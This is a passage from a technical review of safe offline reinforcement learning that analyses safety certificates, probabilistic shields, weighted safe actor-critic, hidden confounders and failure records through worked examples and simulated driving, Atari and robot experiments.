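Jing and Nakahira make no allowance for errors in the Q-function, but their induction shows how such errors would add up. Suppose that every relevant Q-value is within η of the truth. The estimated safety of the starting state is an average of Q-values, so it can be too high by η. At each later test, the Q-value of the chosen action can be too high by η and the average too low by η, so an action that passes can lower the true value by up to 2η. Over H steps, the guarantee falls from 1 − ε to at worst

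1 − ε − (2H + 1) · η

For ε = 0.2 this gives:

| Error η | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.59 | nothing |
| 0.038 | 0.69 | about 0 | nothing |

(If the starting check and the first test use the same estimate, the count is 2H − 1 instead of 2H + 1, which raises the 0.59 to 0.61.)

Actual losses can come close to this limit. Suppose the reference policy always takes an action that never fails, another action fails 2% of the time, and the learner estimates the Q-value of both at 0.99. Both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, and both actions pass. A controller that prefers the riskier action stays safe for ten steps with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82. The reference policy stays safe with probability 1, and the error budget allows a fall to 0.80.

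For the guarantee to drop by no more than 0.05 over ten steps, η must be below about 0.0024. An observed frequency typically comes within 0.0024 of the true probability after about 8,400 records if that probability is near 0.95, but after about 44,000 if it is near 0.5. Probabilities near 0.5 occur in near-failure states, which have the fewest records.

A bias of four percentage points from a hidden confounder is enough to remove the ten-step guarantee, however long the logs are. In the two-state example, the bias for action 1 is 45 percentage points.

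### Errors outside the logs

The Q-values have to be accurate only in the states that the new controller reaches, but in each of those states they must be accurate for the action it takes and for every action the reference policy might take. A small average error over the logs does not ensure this, because the controller may come closer to failure than the operator did.

The truck example in the previous section shows the problem without a hidden confounder. In state 1, braking is 96% safe. In the version where the road usually clears, the learner estimates that continuing is 99% safe because it has no records of state 0, but the true figure is 86%.

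With a reference policy that chooses each option half the time, the certificate requires the truck to continue and forbids braking. With the true values, it would allow only braking. Yet every one-step prediction that could be checked against the logs is correct.

The controller's objective can make matters worse. Suppose a controller chooses the fastest action the certificate allows, and twenty fast actions each have a true Q-value 0.03 below the average. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, each action has about a 7% chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is about 75%. If one does, the controller will choose it because it is fast.

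Underestimates might seem harmless, but they are not always. Suppose the learner puts a perfectly safe reference action at 0.97 and an action that is 98% safe at 0.98, whatever the number of steps left. Neither estimate is too high, yet the riskier action passes, and ten steps of it are 82% safe when the starting check promised 97%. The induction needs estimates that are low in a consistent way:

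Q_est(x, k, u) ≤ Σ_x′ P_interventional(x′ | x, u) · V_est(x′, k − 1)

Here V_est is 0 in any unsafe state. In a safe state, it is the average of Q_est over the reference policy's actions while steps remain, and 1 at the end of the episode. If this inequality holds, the controller's true safety over the whole episode is at least V_est at the start.

The lower limit from the causal Bellman equation satisfies the inequality, even with a memoryless hidden confounder and no latent coverage. Neither Jing and Nakahira nor Zhang and Bareinboim propose combining the two, but the combination would be a valid certificate. In the two-state example with the half-and-half reference policy, it would accept action 0, whose lower limit of 0.725 is above the average of 0.49, and reject action 1.

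Some action would still always pass, but the starting check would now fail when the logs contain too little information. For one step, the certified safety is 49%, or 72.5% if the reference policy always takes action 0, and neither is enough for ε = 0.2. The designer would learn from the failed check that the logs cannot support the guarantee, which the original certificate never shows.

### A shield that can run out of actions

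Jing and Nakahira's proof allows a memoryless hidden confounder because it leaves correcting for the confounder to whoever supplies the Q-function. Proofs that start from the logs usually assume there is no hidden confounder.

A *shield* is a list of permitted actions for each state. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute one from a fixed dataset. The designer also has to specify the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are. For each transition, the method puts an interval around the estimated probability, with a margin of

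√( log(2/δ_T) / (2N) )

on either side. N is the number of records of that action in that state, and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for the whole model divided by the number of possible transitions. The method then works out the worst-case probability, within these intervals, of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. An action is permitted if this probability is above 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.

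Unlike the certificate, the shield responds to missing records. An untried action has the widest possible interval, so the shield blocks it if the worst case leads to failure. If the shield blocks every action in a state, the designer can see that the logs are inadequate there. The safety theorem assumes that every state has at least one permitted action. When a state has none, Galesloot and colleagues permit the action closest to the threshold and any others with similar scores, but the theorem then no longer applies.

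They use the shield to improve on the policy that produced the logs, which they call the baseline. An existing algorithm for *safe policy improvement* keeps the baseline's action probabilities wherever an action has too few records. This is safe only if the baseline is safe, so they first remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide those actions' probability equally among the permitted ones.

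In four simulated benchmarks, with 1,000 runs of each experiment, the shielded algorithms generally did better than the unshielded ones when data were scarce. In the largest benchmark, a simplified Pac-Man, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

These results are weaker evidence about careful operators, because the simulated baselines chose actions at random at least half the time. The theorem may also have contributed little to the gains on small datasets. One benchmark, an icy 8 × 8 grid with holes, has 64 states and four actions, each with up to three outcomes. With Galesloot and colleagues' 10% chance of error for the whole model, a margin of 0.1 requires about 480 records of every action in every state. Small datasets don't contain that many, so the shield probably relied on the fallback rule much of the time.

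The theorem also bounds the risk of an action only on the assumption that the safest available actions follow it, so the risk of a whole episode can be higher. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore past risk to keep the calculation tractable. Suppose a truck has to complete ten legs, and on each leg it can take a slow road that is always safe or a fast one that is 90% safe. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits the fast road on every leg, because the truck could take slow roads from then on. A truck that always takes the fast road arrives safely in only 35% of journeys. The certificate would prevent this, because the fast road scores below the average of any reference policy that sometimes takes the slow road, and a reference policy that always takes the fast road would fail the starting check.

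The shield's proof rules out hidden confounders by assuming that the baseline policy chose actions using only the recorded state, so that the logged frequencies approach the true transition probabilities. In the two-state example, if the estimates are the raw frequencies, 10,000 visits give an interval of about 0.97 to 1 for the safety of action 1, but the true value is 0.55. The worst-case value for action 0 is about 0.95. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits both actions. If the designer lowers θ to 0.04 for more safety, the shield permits only action 1.

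New data could correct this. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a shield designed for fixed datasets as the controller gathers experience. Records from a controller that cannot see w follow the interventional probabilities, so they would reveal confounding as well as fill gaps. But an engineer who pools them with the old logs will be slow to detect the confounding. With 2,500 old records of action 1 and no failures among them, the pooled failure rate reaches 4% only after about 240 new uses, about 110 of them failures. If the engineer keeps the new records separate, five uses have a 95% chance of including a failure.

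### Staying as safe as a reference policy

The *weighted safe actor-critic* (WSAC) needs less coverage because its guarantee is only relative to a reference policy, which the designer supplies and which can be the operator's own. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* for problems in which every step has a reward and a cost, and the average discounted cost must stay within a limit. WSAC searches for a policy that earns at least as much reward as the reference policy at no greater cost.

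It learns one Q-function for reward and another for cost. Among the functions that fit the logs reasonably well, it picks one that makes the new policy's reward look low relative to the logged actions and one that makes its cost look high. It then improves the policy using the score

Q_reward(x, u) − λ · max(0, Q_cost(x, u) − the reference policy's average Q_cost in x)

where λ is a large number. The penalty falls only on actions that cost more than the reference policy's average, so it resembles a softer version of the certificate's test.

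Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's cost exceeds the reference policy's by no more than a sum of error terms. One term is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. Another is 1/((1 − γ)λ), which is 0.01 for a discount factor γ of 0.9 and λ = 1,000. The rest depend on how well the optimiser works and how well the chosen class of functions can represent the true Q-functions.

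WSAC's proof requires the logs to cover only the reference policy. Earlier proofs for safe offline learning required the logs to cover every policy. Wei and colleagues call that impossible in this setting, because someone would have to collect data from every dangerous state and action. WSAC does without this coverage by assuming high costs where there are no records. That works only if the class of functions includes one that fits the logs and is high in the unrecorded states. For example, a table could assign the truck's state 0 the maximum cost, which a straight line fitted to the other states could not do.

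WSAC was the only one of seven methods to stay within the cost limit in all four simulated control tasks. Its average cost was 0.51 on a scale where the limit is 1, compared with 1.20 for imitating the logged behaviour. But WSAC's theorem sets no absolute limit on risk, so if the reference policy is unsafe, the new policy may be equally unsafe.

WSAC's proof also excludes hidden confounders, because it assumes that the next state depends on the recorded state and action in the same way in the logs as in deployment. A confounder would make the operator's record a misleading benchmark. If no reference policy is available, Wei and colleagues suggest copying the operator's behaviour from the logs. In the two-state example, the operator fails on 2.5% of steps, but a copy without access to w fails on 15%.

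The penalty would also favour the wrong action. In the logs, action 0 has a single-step failure rate of 3.3%, which is above the operator's average, so it is penalised. Action 1 appears never to fail, so it is not. WSAC's pessimism does not correct this, and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* makes the same point about conservative Q-learning, a popular pessimistic method.

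*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to protect individuals from harm that a good average outcome can hide, but it too assumes that the logs record every confounder. It acknowledges that observed data cannot verify this assumption and leaves limiting harm under hidden confounding to future work.

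## Simulations with a hidden cause in the logs

In a simulation, researchers can hide a variable from the learner and still know its value, so they can compare the learner's conclusions with the truth. They usually record a controller with access to every variable and then delete part of the record. These experiments cover a small driving problem, video games and simulated robots. They clearly show that standard methods can fail badly when variables are hidden, but the cause of those failures is less clear.

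### A driver who brakes on slippery roads

Jing and Nakahira tested their certificate on a simulated car with a position p and a speed v, both whole numbers. The speed limit is 3 in the first four positions of every ten and 5 in the other six. At each step the controller requests a change of speed u, from −3 (hard braking) to 1 (accelerating), and the car moves by

p′ = p + v

v′ = max(0, v + e + n)

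where n is a random number from −2 to 2 and e is the change that the wheels deliver. To get e, the simulation adds a random error of −1, 0 or 1 to u and then moves the result w units towards zero. The hidden variable w is the slipperiness of the road, from 0 to 3. On a dry road, a request of −3 with no random error slows the car by 3, but if w is 2 it slows the car by only 1. The simulation draws w afresh at each step, so the memoryless assumption holds.

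The logged driver can feel how slippery the road is. Near the speed limit on a slippery road, the driver requests −3 or −2 at least 90% of the time and accelerates 1% of the time. On a dry road, the driver chooses all five actions equally often.

The simulations compared the certificate with a *control barrier function*, which gives each state a score that is positive within the speed limit and negative above it. The barrier method permits an action if the expected score at the next step is high enough. Both controllers requested the highest acceleration that their test permitted. Episodes lasted 10 steps with a risk tolerance of 20%, and each controller drove 100 trajectories in each of 100 simulations. Only the certificate met the 80% safety target.

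However, the controller using the certificate received an unbiased Q-function, while the one using the barrier method received probabilities from the confounded logs. The experiment therefore could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data, and it did not test whether anyone could learn an adequate Q-function from this driver's records.

The published probabilities make it possible to separate them for a single state. Suppose the car is at position 9 with speed 4 and has one step left. It is about to enter a zone with a limit of 3, and the road is equally likely to be dry (w = 0) or slightly slippery (w = 1). The chance of being within the limit at the next step is:

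| Requested change of speed | True safety | Logged safety |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 86.7% | 83.8% |
| −2 | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| −1 | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 26.7% | 20.6% |

The direction of the bias depends on the action. Hard braking looks less effective than it is because most of it was logged on the slippery road, where brakes work poorly. Light braking looks more effective than it is because the driver mostly used it on the dry road. The ranking of the actions is still correct, and no error exceeds about six percentage points, compared with 45 points in the two-state example.

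Even so, these errors change what both controllers do:

| Method | Input | Action | True safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | true probabilities | −2 | 70% |
| Certificate | logged probabilities | −1 | 53% |
| Barrier function | true probabilities | 1 | 27% |
| Barrier function | logged probabilities | 0 | 40% |

The certificate permits any action that is at least as safe as the average of all five actions, since its reference policy chooses at random. Light braking falls just below the true average of 55.3% but above the logged average of 53.7%, so a certificate based on the confounded logs would permit it. This would weaken the certificate by 17 percentage points in this state.

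The barrier method does better with the probabilities from the confounded logs than with the true ones. With the true probabilities, it would let the car accelerate, although the car would then break the limit 73% of the time. Jing and Nakahira chose the method's settings to guarantee the 80% target under an earlier theorem, which is hard to reconcile with such a permissive test. The driver accelerates less often on slippery roads, where accelerating has less effect, so the logged probabilities overstate how much speed it adds. The hidden variable therefore cannot have led the method to accelerate where it would not have done so with the true probabilities. It may have contributed to the method's failure elsewhere, because the logs make light braking look better than it is.

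Two published graphs show the certificate's success. One gives the share of cars within the limit at each step. The other gives the chance of staying within the limit from a given step onwards if the certificate controls the car before that step and the random reference policy controls it afterwards. Neither graph gives the chance that a car controlled by the certificate stays within the limit for the whole episode, although the proof covers that chance too if the Q-function is exact.

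A car that breaks the limit also loses the certificate's protection for a time, because its Q-values are all zero and every action passes. The controller then commands full acceleration until the car happens to slow down or reaches a zone with a higher limit. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns episodes without a violation, but a designer would want a separate rule for recovering from one.

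Coverage stayed the same throughout, and latent coverage holds because the driver takes every action at least 1% of the time at every level of slipperiness. Some records would still be scarce, however. In the state above, only one visit in 200 combines a slippery road with acceleration, so collecting 100 such records would take about 20,000 visits to that position and speed. An analyst who had to estimate the Q-function would face this shortage in many states.

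### Video games with part of the screen hidden

Li and colleagues tested learning itself on a much larger scale, using twelve Atari games. The demonstrator is a skilled neural network that receives the whole screen, while the learners receive a screen with some areas blanked out. These areas include the opponent's paddle in Pong, the gopher's tunnel in Gopher, and the right half of the ring in Boxing.

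Causal-DQN combines the lower limit from the causal Bellman equation with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen. It searches a random sample of possible states for the worst one. The three comparison methods were standard deep Q-networks. One learned from the demonstrator's play, another did the same with a memory, and the third learned from its own play on the masked screen. Each learner had a million steps, and the scores below are averages over five runs.

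| Game | Demonstrator | Random play | Standard, own play | Standard, demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.7 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 258 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| *Average share of the demonstrator's score, 12 games* | *1.00* | *0.00* | *0.13* | *0.10* | *1.04* |

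Causal-DQN beat the standard networks in all twelve games and the demonstrator in seven. In Pong it learned to place the ball in the corners, where the opponent can't return it. In Gopher it stopped chasing the gopher underground. Instead it waited near the centre and moved only when the gopher dug its way out, which worked better than the demonstrator's strategy.

Confounding may not explain most of these large differences. In six of the games, including Breakout, Li and colleagues list only the score and the remaining lives as hidden. These might indicate how far a game has progressed, but they have little to do with where the ball goes next. Yet in Breakout the standard network did no better than random play, and Causal-DQN scored about a hundred times as much. A hidden variable that barely affects the outcome should not produce a gap that large.

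Thin coverage is a more likely explanation for Breakout. A skilled demonstrator seldom makes bad moves, so a standard network that overestimates their value has few records to correct the error. Causal-DQN lowers the estimate of every action the demonstrator did not take. Suppose there is no hidden variable, two actions are both worth 10 points, the worst outcome is worth zero, and the demonstrator takes the first action 90% of the time. The causal lower limits are 9 and 1, so the learner chooses the first action, as the demonstrator usually does. In Breakout, a method that imitated the demonstrator might have done as well. The experiment included no imitation learner and no pessimistic offline method, so its results don't show whether the benefit came from protection against confounding or from staying close to an expert.

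The standard network that learned from its own play also failed, even though it had no confounded data. Li and colleagues report that its scores usually began to rise only after three million steps. The comparison therefore partly measures how hard it is to learn from a masked screen in a million steps.

The training also wasn't strictly offline, because the detailed version of the algorithm queries the demonstrator as learning proceeds and sometimes takes a random action in the game instead. Random actions don't depend on the hidden part of the screen, so these steps are unconfounded. They also cover actions the demonstrator avoids. A fixed set of hospital or fleet records would contain no such steps unless someone had randomised some of the decisions.

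The proof of the lower limit also does not apply to these games, because it requires a memoryless hidden variable and an opponent's paddle stays close to where it was a moment earlier. The random sample of states may also miss the worst one. Causal-DQN's good scores show that the method can work when its assumptions fail, but its estimates are still not guarantees. The scores also measure points rather than the probability of avoiding failure, so an agent with a high average could still fail disastrously on occasion.

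### Simulated robots with missing sensors

Another approach uses confounded logs only to guide a controller that then learns by trial and error. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* tests it on simulated robots, including the Hopper, a one-legged machine that must hop forwards without falling. In one version, the learner does not receive the angle of the thigh joint, one of the 11 measurements the Hopper normally reports, although the controllers that produced the logs did.

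The method computes an upper limit on the value of each state from the causal Bellman equation. It assumes the best about actions that the logged controller did not take, where Causal-DQN assumes the worst. The online learner then receives the reward

r + β · [γ · φ(x′) − φ(x)]

where r is the ordinary reward, φ is the upper limit and β sets the strength of the advice. This is *potential-based reward shaping*. Moving to a state with a higher φ earns a bonus and moving back costs about as much, so the learner cannot profit by going round in circles. Shaping of this form does not change which policy is best. A wrong φ can waste the learner's time, but it should not mislead a learner that trains for long enough.

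This is a sensible way to use logs that can't be fully trusted, but the runs departed slightly from the theory. The learner discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the shaping term used a discount of 1. As a result, each later state adds about 1% of its scaled potential to the total reward, and this amount doesn't cancel out, so an incorrect φ could change which policy is best.

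The experiments covered six robot tasks and 18 choices of hidden measurements, with about two to four million logged steps per task. The baseline was soft actor-critic, a standard online method, with the same sensors missing and no advice from logs. One alternative took its advice from conservative Q-learning, which is pessimistic. Another gave the learner a memory and no advice. The figures are the best average scores that each learner reached during training:

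| Robot and hidden measurements | No advice | Advice from conservative Q-learning | Memory, no advice | Causal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, thigh angle | 1,450 | 1,096 | 2,432 | 2,762 |
| Hopper, forward speed | 3,321 | 1,038 | 2,878 | 3,183 |
| Hopper, all joint and torso angles | 304 | 557 | 460 | 305 |
| Half-cheetah, forward speed | 896 | 373 | 7,939 | 1,103 |
| Ant, forward speed | 3,084 | 2,792 | 994 | 3,389 |
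| *Mean ratio to no advice, 18 settings* | *1.00* | *0.85* | *1.93* | *1.29* |
| *Median ratio* | *1.00* | *0.85* | *0.89* | *1.09* |

The Hopper scores about 3,500 with all its sensors. Hiding the thigh angle cut this by more than half, and the causal advice recovered most of the loss. The runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 1,123 without advice and 836 with it. With five runs per condition, the improvement is about twice its standard error, so the result for this setting is suggestive but not conclusive. The results across all settings are more convincing, since causal advice beat no advice in 15 of the 18, though sometimes by very little.

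Advice from conservative Q-learning reduced the Hopper's score when the thigh angle was hidden and lowered the average across the 18 settings. This is consistent with the earlier argument that pessimism about scarce records does not correct for confounding. But the experiment tested only whether the method's value estimates make good advice. It did not test conservative Q-learning in its usual role, which is to produce a finished controller from the logs.

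The learner with a memory had the highest mean score, but about half of that mean comes from two settings where it scored roughly nine times the baseline. It did worse than the baseline in 11 of the 18 settings. Where it succeeded, it could probably reconstruct the missing measurement from past observations, for example by working out speed from successive positions. Such hidden variables persist from step to step, but the theorem behind the upper limit assumes memoryless ones, so these robot simulations test the theorem outside its stated conditions.

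The neural version of the upper limit also approximates several exact quantities. For example, it weights the two terms of the causal Bellman equation by the estimated densities of two actions, and these weights need not add up to 1. The result is a useful guide, but it isn't proven to be an upper limit, which matters less for reward shaping than it would for a safety certificate.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the advice separately on Hopper records from beginner, intermediate and expert controllers, and on all three together. Expert records gave the best advice and the mixture nearly matched them, while beginner and intermediate records were still better than no advice. Expert and beginner records differ in coverage as well as skill, and the experiment did not separate the two. The researchers name coverage as a difficulty because some logs have too little variety in their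 actions to determine which alternatives were plausible or where they would have led.

The main safety drawback of this approach is its live training. The Hopper learners took a million live steps and fell many times, which is harmless only in a simulator.

### Thin coverage and a hidden variable together

According to Liao and colleagues, confounding, thin coverage and differences between sites commonly occur together in practice. An experiment can vary the first two by removing progressively more records of certain actions from confounded logs. What the experiment measures depends on which records are removed.

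The two-state example shows why. In it, action 1 is dangerous only when w = 1 and has a true safety of 55%. The table gives the results of estimating that safety from 1,000 visits when the learner can't see w. The standard error measures only sampling noise, while the total error also includes the bias.

| Takes action 1 when w = 0 | Takes action 1 when w = 1 | Records of action 1 | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical total error |
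|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 200 | 55% | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 2% | 2% | 20 | 55% | 11 points | 11 points |
| 20% | 2% | 110 | 92% | 2.6 points | 37 points |
| 2% | 0.2% | 11 | 92% | 8.3 points | 38 points |
| 20% | 0.2% | 101 | 99% | 0.9 points | 44 points |

Without confounding, removing nine tenths of the records triples the error. If the operator already favours action 1 when w = 0, removing nine tenths of the records evenly hardly changes the error, because the bias is much larger than the sampling noise. The bias does not change, since it depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

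In the last row, the operator almost stops taking action 1 when it is dangerous but otherwise acts as before. This removes only nine of the log's 110 records, but the total error rises to 44 points, the largest in the table. Because nearly all the remaining records are successes, the standard error falls below one point, the smallest in the table, which would lead an analyst who relied on standard errors to trust this estimate most.

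Deleting records at random, or according to the recorded state and action, thins the logs evenly. This tests how well a method works with scarce data. The deletions imitate a careful operator, who avoids an action because of something the log omits, only if they depend on the hidden variable. The lower limit from the causal Bellman equation remains valid in every row of the table, but it would never exceed 11% with unlimited data, so a method can be safe throughout such an experiment without being useful.

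An unplanned test of both faults appears in an appendix by Li and colleagues. They repeated the Atari experiments with a second demonstrator, which was stronger than the first in nearly every game. With its data, Causal-DQN scored higher in seven games, but in Boxing it collapsed:

| Demonstrator | Hidden half of the ring | Demonstrator's score | Standard network | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
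| First | right | 89 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Second | right | 100 | −7.6 | −16.9 |
| Second | left | 100 | still failed | about 100 |

The first demonstrator fights in the centre of the ring, while the second fights in the right half. When the experimenters hid the right half, the second demonstrator's records contained almost no boxing visible to the learner. Causal-DQN then lost by more than the standard network did, even though its data came from a better player. When the experimenters hid the left half instead, Causal-DQN matched the demonstrator.

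Li and colleagues conclude that their method cannot learn useful behaviour if the demonstrator never acts in the visible area. The collapse supports this, and the last row shows that the demonstrator's style alone cannot explain it. But moving the mask gave the learner records of useful play in the area it could see, and also left little in the hidden half that affected the demonstrator's decisions. The recovery could therefore be due to better coverage, weaker confounding or both.

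To separate the effects of thin coverage and hidden information, the experiment would need a demonstrator that sometimes fights in the visible half. The mask would stay fixed while the share of those fights varied. Another set of runs would let the learner see the whole ring without changing how the demonstrator chooses its location. If scores still fell as the demonstrator spent less time on the left, thin coverage would be the cause, because nothing would be hidden.

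Causal-DQN is designed to be cautious, so its lower limit should fall towards the worst possible value where the logs contain little information. But a controller must still choose an action when all the estimates are low. In Boxing, Causal-DQN chose badly and lost. A vehicle using it would need some other way to stop.

### What a simulated confounder can show

Simulations are useful for exposing methods that fail. If a controller fails when an experimenter hides one measurement and everything else is known, nobody should rely on it when several unknown measurements are missing. Simulations can also show that a method works when one of its assumptions is violated. Causal-DQN and causal reward shaping both worked in simulations with persistent hidden variables, although their theorems assume that hidden variables do not persist.

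In the Hopper experiments, the researchers tested statistically whether each hidden measurement was related to the logged action and to the next state, after accounting for everything the learner could see. Every one was related to both, so hiding any of these measurements creates the conditions for confounding. These tests are impossible with real records, which do not contain the values of the hidden variable.

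Success in a simulation is hard to carry over to real logs, partly because experimenters choose what to hide. Li and colleagues chose to blank out areas that the demonstrator used but a good player could manage without, which kept the games winnable and the comparison informative. In safety problems, the hidden variable may be essential. If no policy that ignores a patient's allergy is acceptably safe, training a robust learner can at best show that it should not make the decisions. In the Hopper simulation, no method learned to hop well when all the joint and torso angles were missing, which hints at this problem.

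The experimenter also decides, directly or by choosing the demonstrator, how the operator responds to the hidden variable. In the slippery-road simulation, the driver never rules out an action completely, which gives the simulation its latent coverage and keeps its errors small. A driver who refused to accelerate on ice, or who also avoided slippery roads, would leave different gaps in the logs. The design also determines the direction of the bias, which here would make a learner too cautious about accelerating.

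Finally, these simulations test the controller in the same environment that produced the logs, with the hidden variable following the same rules. Liao and colleagues point out that simulators and laboratories may omit mechanisms that matter in use. How often each situation occurs can also change, which can alter the best action in a situation if a relevant variable is hidden, but not if every relevant variable is recorded. In the two-state example, w = 1 occurs half the time and action 0 is much safer. If w = 1 occurred less than one time in ten, as ice might after a move to a warmer region, action 1 would be safer, even though the roads, the brakes and everything recorded in the logs worked as before.

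## Simulations with few or no recorded failures

These experiments treat the recorded state as complete and test how many failures a learner needs in its data. Their results seem to conflict. Some learners stay safe when trained on logs without failures, some become safer when researchers add failures, and others become safer when researchers remove them. Much of the conflict comes from how the learner uses a failed run. A controller becomes more dangerous if it copies the run's actions, but safer if the learner uses the outcome to lower the estimated safety of nearby states.

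### Narrow data that keep a learner safe

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) argue in favor of narrow data. They trained controllers for the Hopper, the one-legged robot from the previous section, on logs with the wrong rewards. One version gave every step a reward of zero, another a random number between 0 and 1, and a third the negative of the true reward. The learned controllers often did better than both the controllers that had produced the logs and direct imitation. They also stayed upright for longer. The effect appeared with at least five learning algorithms and across dozens of datasets.

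The explanation depends on both pessimism and where each record stops. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps. Runs along the middle of a path last all ten, while runs along the edge stop after three because the robot falls. Suppose also that the wrong reward is −1 per step in the middle and +1 per step at the edge. The middle then totals −10, and the edge totals 3 plus whatever reward the learner assumes for the seven missing steps. If it assumes −2 for each, the edge totals −11 and the robot keeps to the middle despite the wrong reward. If it assumes −1, the lowest reward in the logs, the edge totals −4 and the robot walks along the edge.

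Li and colleagues call this effect the *survival instinct*. A sufficiently pessimistic learner avoids actions that lead, even many steps later, to places where the records stop. Plain imitation doesn't avoid these actions, because the logs also include steps near those places. In a grid world where the agent had to reach a key and avoid lava, the logged runs stopped early if they touched the lava. A pessimistic learner reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while the imitator failed.

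The theorem behind this result has three main conditions:

- The learner must be pessimistic enough, as in the example.
- The logs must cover the best policy (single-policy coverage).
- The data must be *positively biased*. Among policies that stay within the logged states and actions, any that does well on the wrong reward must also be close to the best on the true one.

The learned policy is then nearly optimal, with only a small chance of leaving the logged states. This also limits the chance of failure, provided that the logs contain no failed states. Failure records can remove this protection if nothing marks them as failures. If someone had kept recording after each fall, the edge would also have ten recorded steps, and nothing would lead a learner with zero rewards to avoid it.

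The bias can also be harmful, and Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward would then fail to produce the right behaviour. For example, if a supervisor switches off the recorder whenever a vehicle has parked safely, the data end at parking, so a pessimistic learner avoids parking.

They conclude that safe offline learning needs no special algorithm when the logs contain only safe states. Later experiments do not test this claim directly, but several compare learners trained with and without failure records, and including the records usually helps.

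### Collision records as warnings

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to cross cluttered rooms using a laser scanner and no map. Their dataset had 200,000 steps, and steps from successful runs outnumbered those from runs that ended in a collision by nine to one.

The value estimates are trained on both successful runs and collisions, but the policy copies actions only from successful runs. It gives more weight to actions with a larger advantage, which is how far an action's estimated value exceeds the usual value in its state. With the experiment's settings, raising the advantage by 1 multiplies an action's weight by about 2.7. Collision records lower the estimated value of states near an obstacle, which reduces the weight of actions from successful runs that passed close to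 it.

The tests covered three rooms, including the one that supplied the data:

| Training | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Goal reached, all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions inform values only | 10.9% | 25.3% | 85.3% |
| Successful runs only | 12.3% | 27.4% | 83.3% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 13.1% | 30.7% | 82.2% |
| Both kinds of run, mixed | 14.8% | 32.4% | 80.8% |

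Mixing in the failures made the robot less safe than leaving them out, which supports the idea that the robot should not learn actions from them. The benefit of using them as warnings is less certain, because the top two rows differ by 1.4 percentage points and the typical standard deviations are 1.6 and 2.7.

The gap between the top and bottom rows is larger but may have two causes. Wang and colleagues excluded collision records from policy training and also reduced their share of the data for value training. Collision records made up a tenth of the dataset but only 1.5% of each training batch, or about four records in 256. The researchers did not vary that share separately, nor did they vary the nine-to-one ratio.

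In demonstrations with real wheeled and four-legged robots, only the controller that used collisions as warnings reached its goals without a collision. But the demonstrations covered few courses, and this controller still crashed in a quarter of its attempts in the hardest simulated room, so it is still far from safe.

### Taking failures out of the data

The most direct test of removing failures is in *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026). They used fifteen simulated robot tasks and called a run unsafe if its total safety cost exceeded the task's limit. They estimated that a policy trained to imitate every run had a 63% chance of exceeding the limit, compared with 24% for one trained to imitate only the safe runs.

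That filter requires a label on every run. Haroon and Fleming replaced most of the labels with comparisons between short clips, each of which recorded only which clip was safer. From these comparisons, a neural network learns a score V for each state such that

probability that clip A is safer than clip B = 1 / (1 + exp(sum of V over B − sum of V over A))

The method averages V over each run, keeps the runs above a threshold, and trains a policy to imitate them. In the experiments, the simulator's cost function supplied the comparisons, so the results do not show how well human judges would do.

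A statistical test sets the threshold using 200 randomly chosen runs, each with a one-bit label for whether it exceeded its budget. The test begins with the top 15% of scores and checks whether more than a quarter of those runs could be unsafe. When the dataset is large and about 30 of the labelled runs fall in that group, the group passes only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. The test then lowers the threshold in stages until a group fails. If the first group fails, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

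The chance of certifying a selection that is more than 25% unsafe is at most 10%. To pass reliably, a selection must be well below 25% unsafe. With 30 labelled runs, a selection that is 10% unsafe passes about 82% of the time, and one that is 20% unsafe passes only about 26% of the time.

The 10% limit applies to the share of all possible draws of the 200 labels that lead to a wrong certificate. Because draws that lead to no certificate also count toward the total, the chance that a given certificate is wrong can be higher than 10%. On the simulated Ant robot, fewer than 1% of repeated draws produced a certificate, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reading a certificate together with an estimate of how often the test would produce one.

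The resulting policies kept their average cost within budget on twelve of the fifteen tasks, the same number as when every run was labeled. Only four tasks received a certificate, and it covers the training set, not the policy. For the Swimmer robot, 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even when every training run was within budget, the Swimmer's cost was 37. Even with clean data, an imitator makes small errors that can take it into states the training runs never reached.

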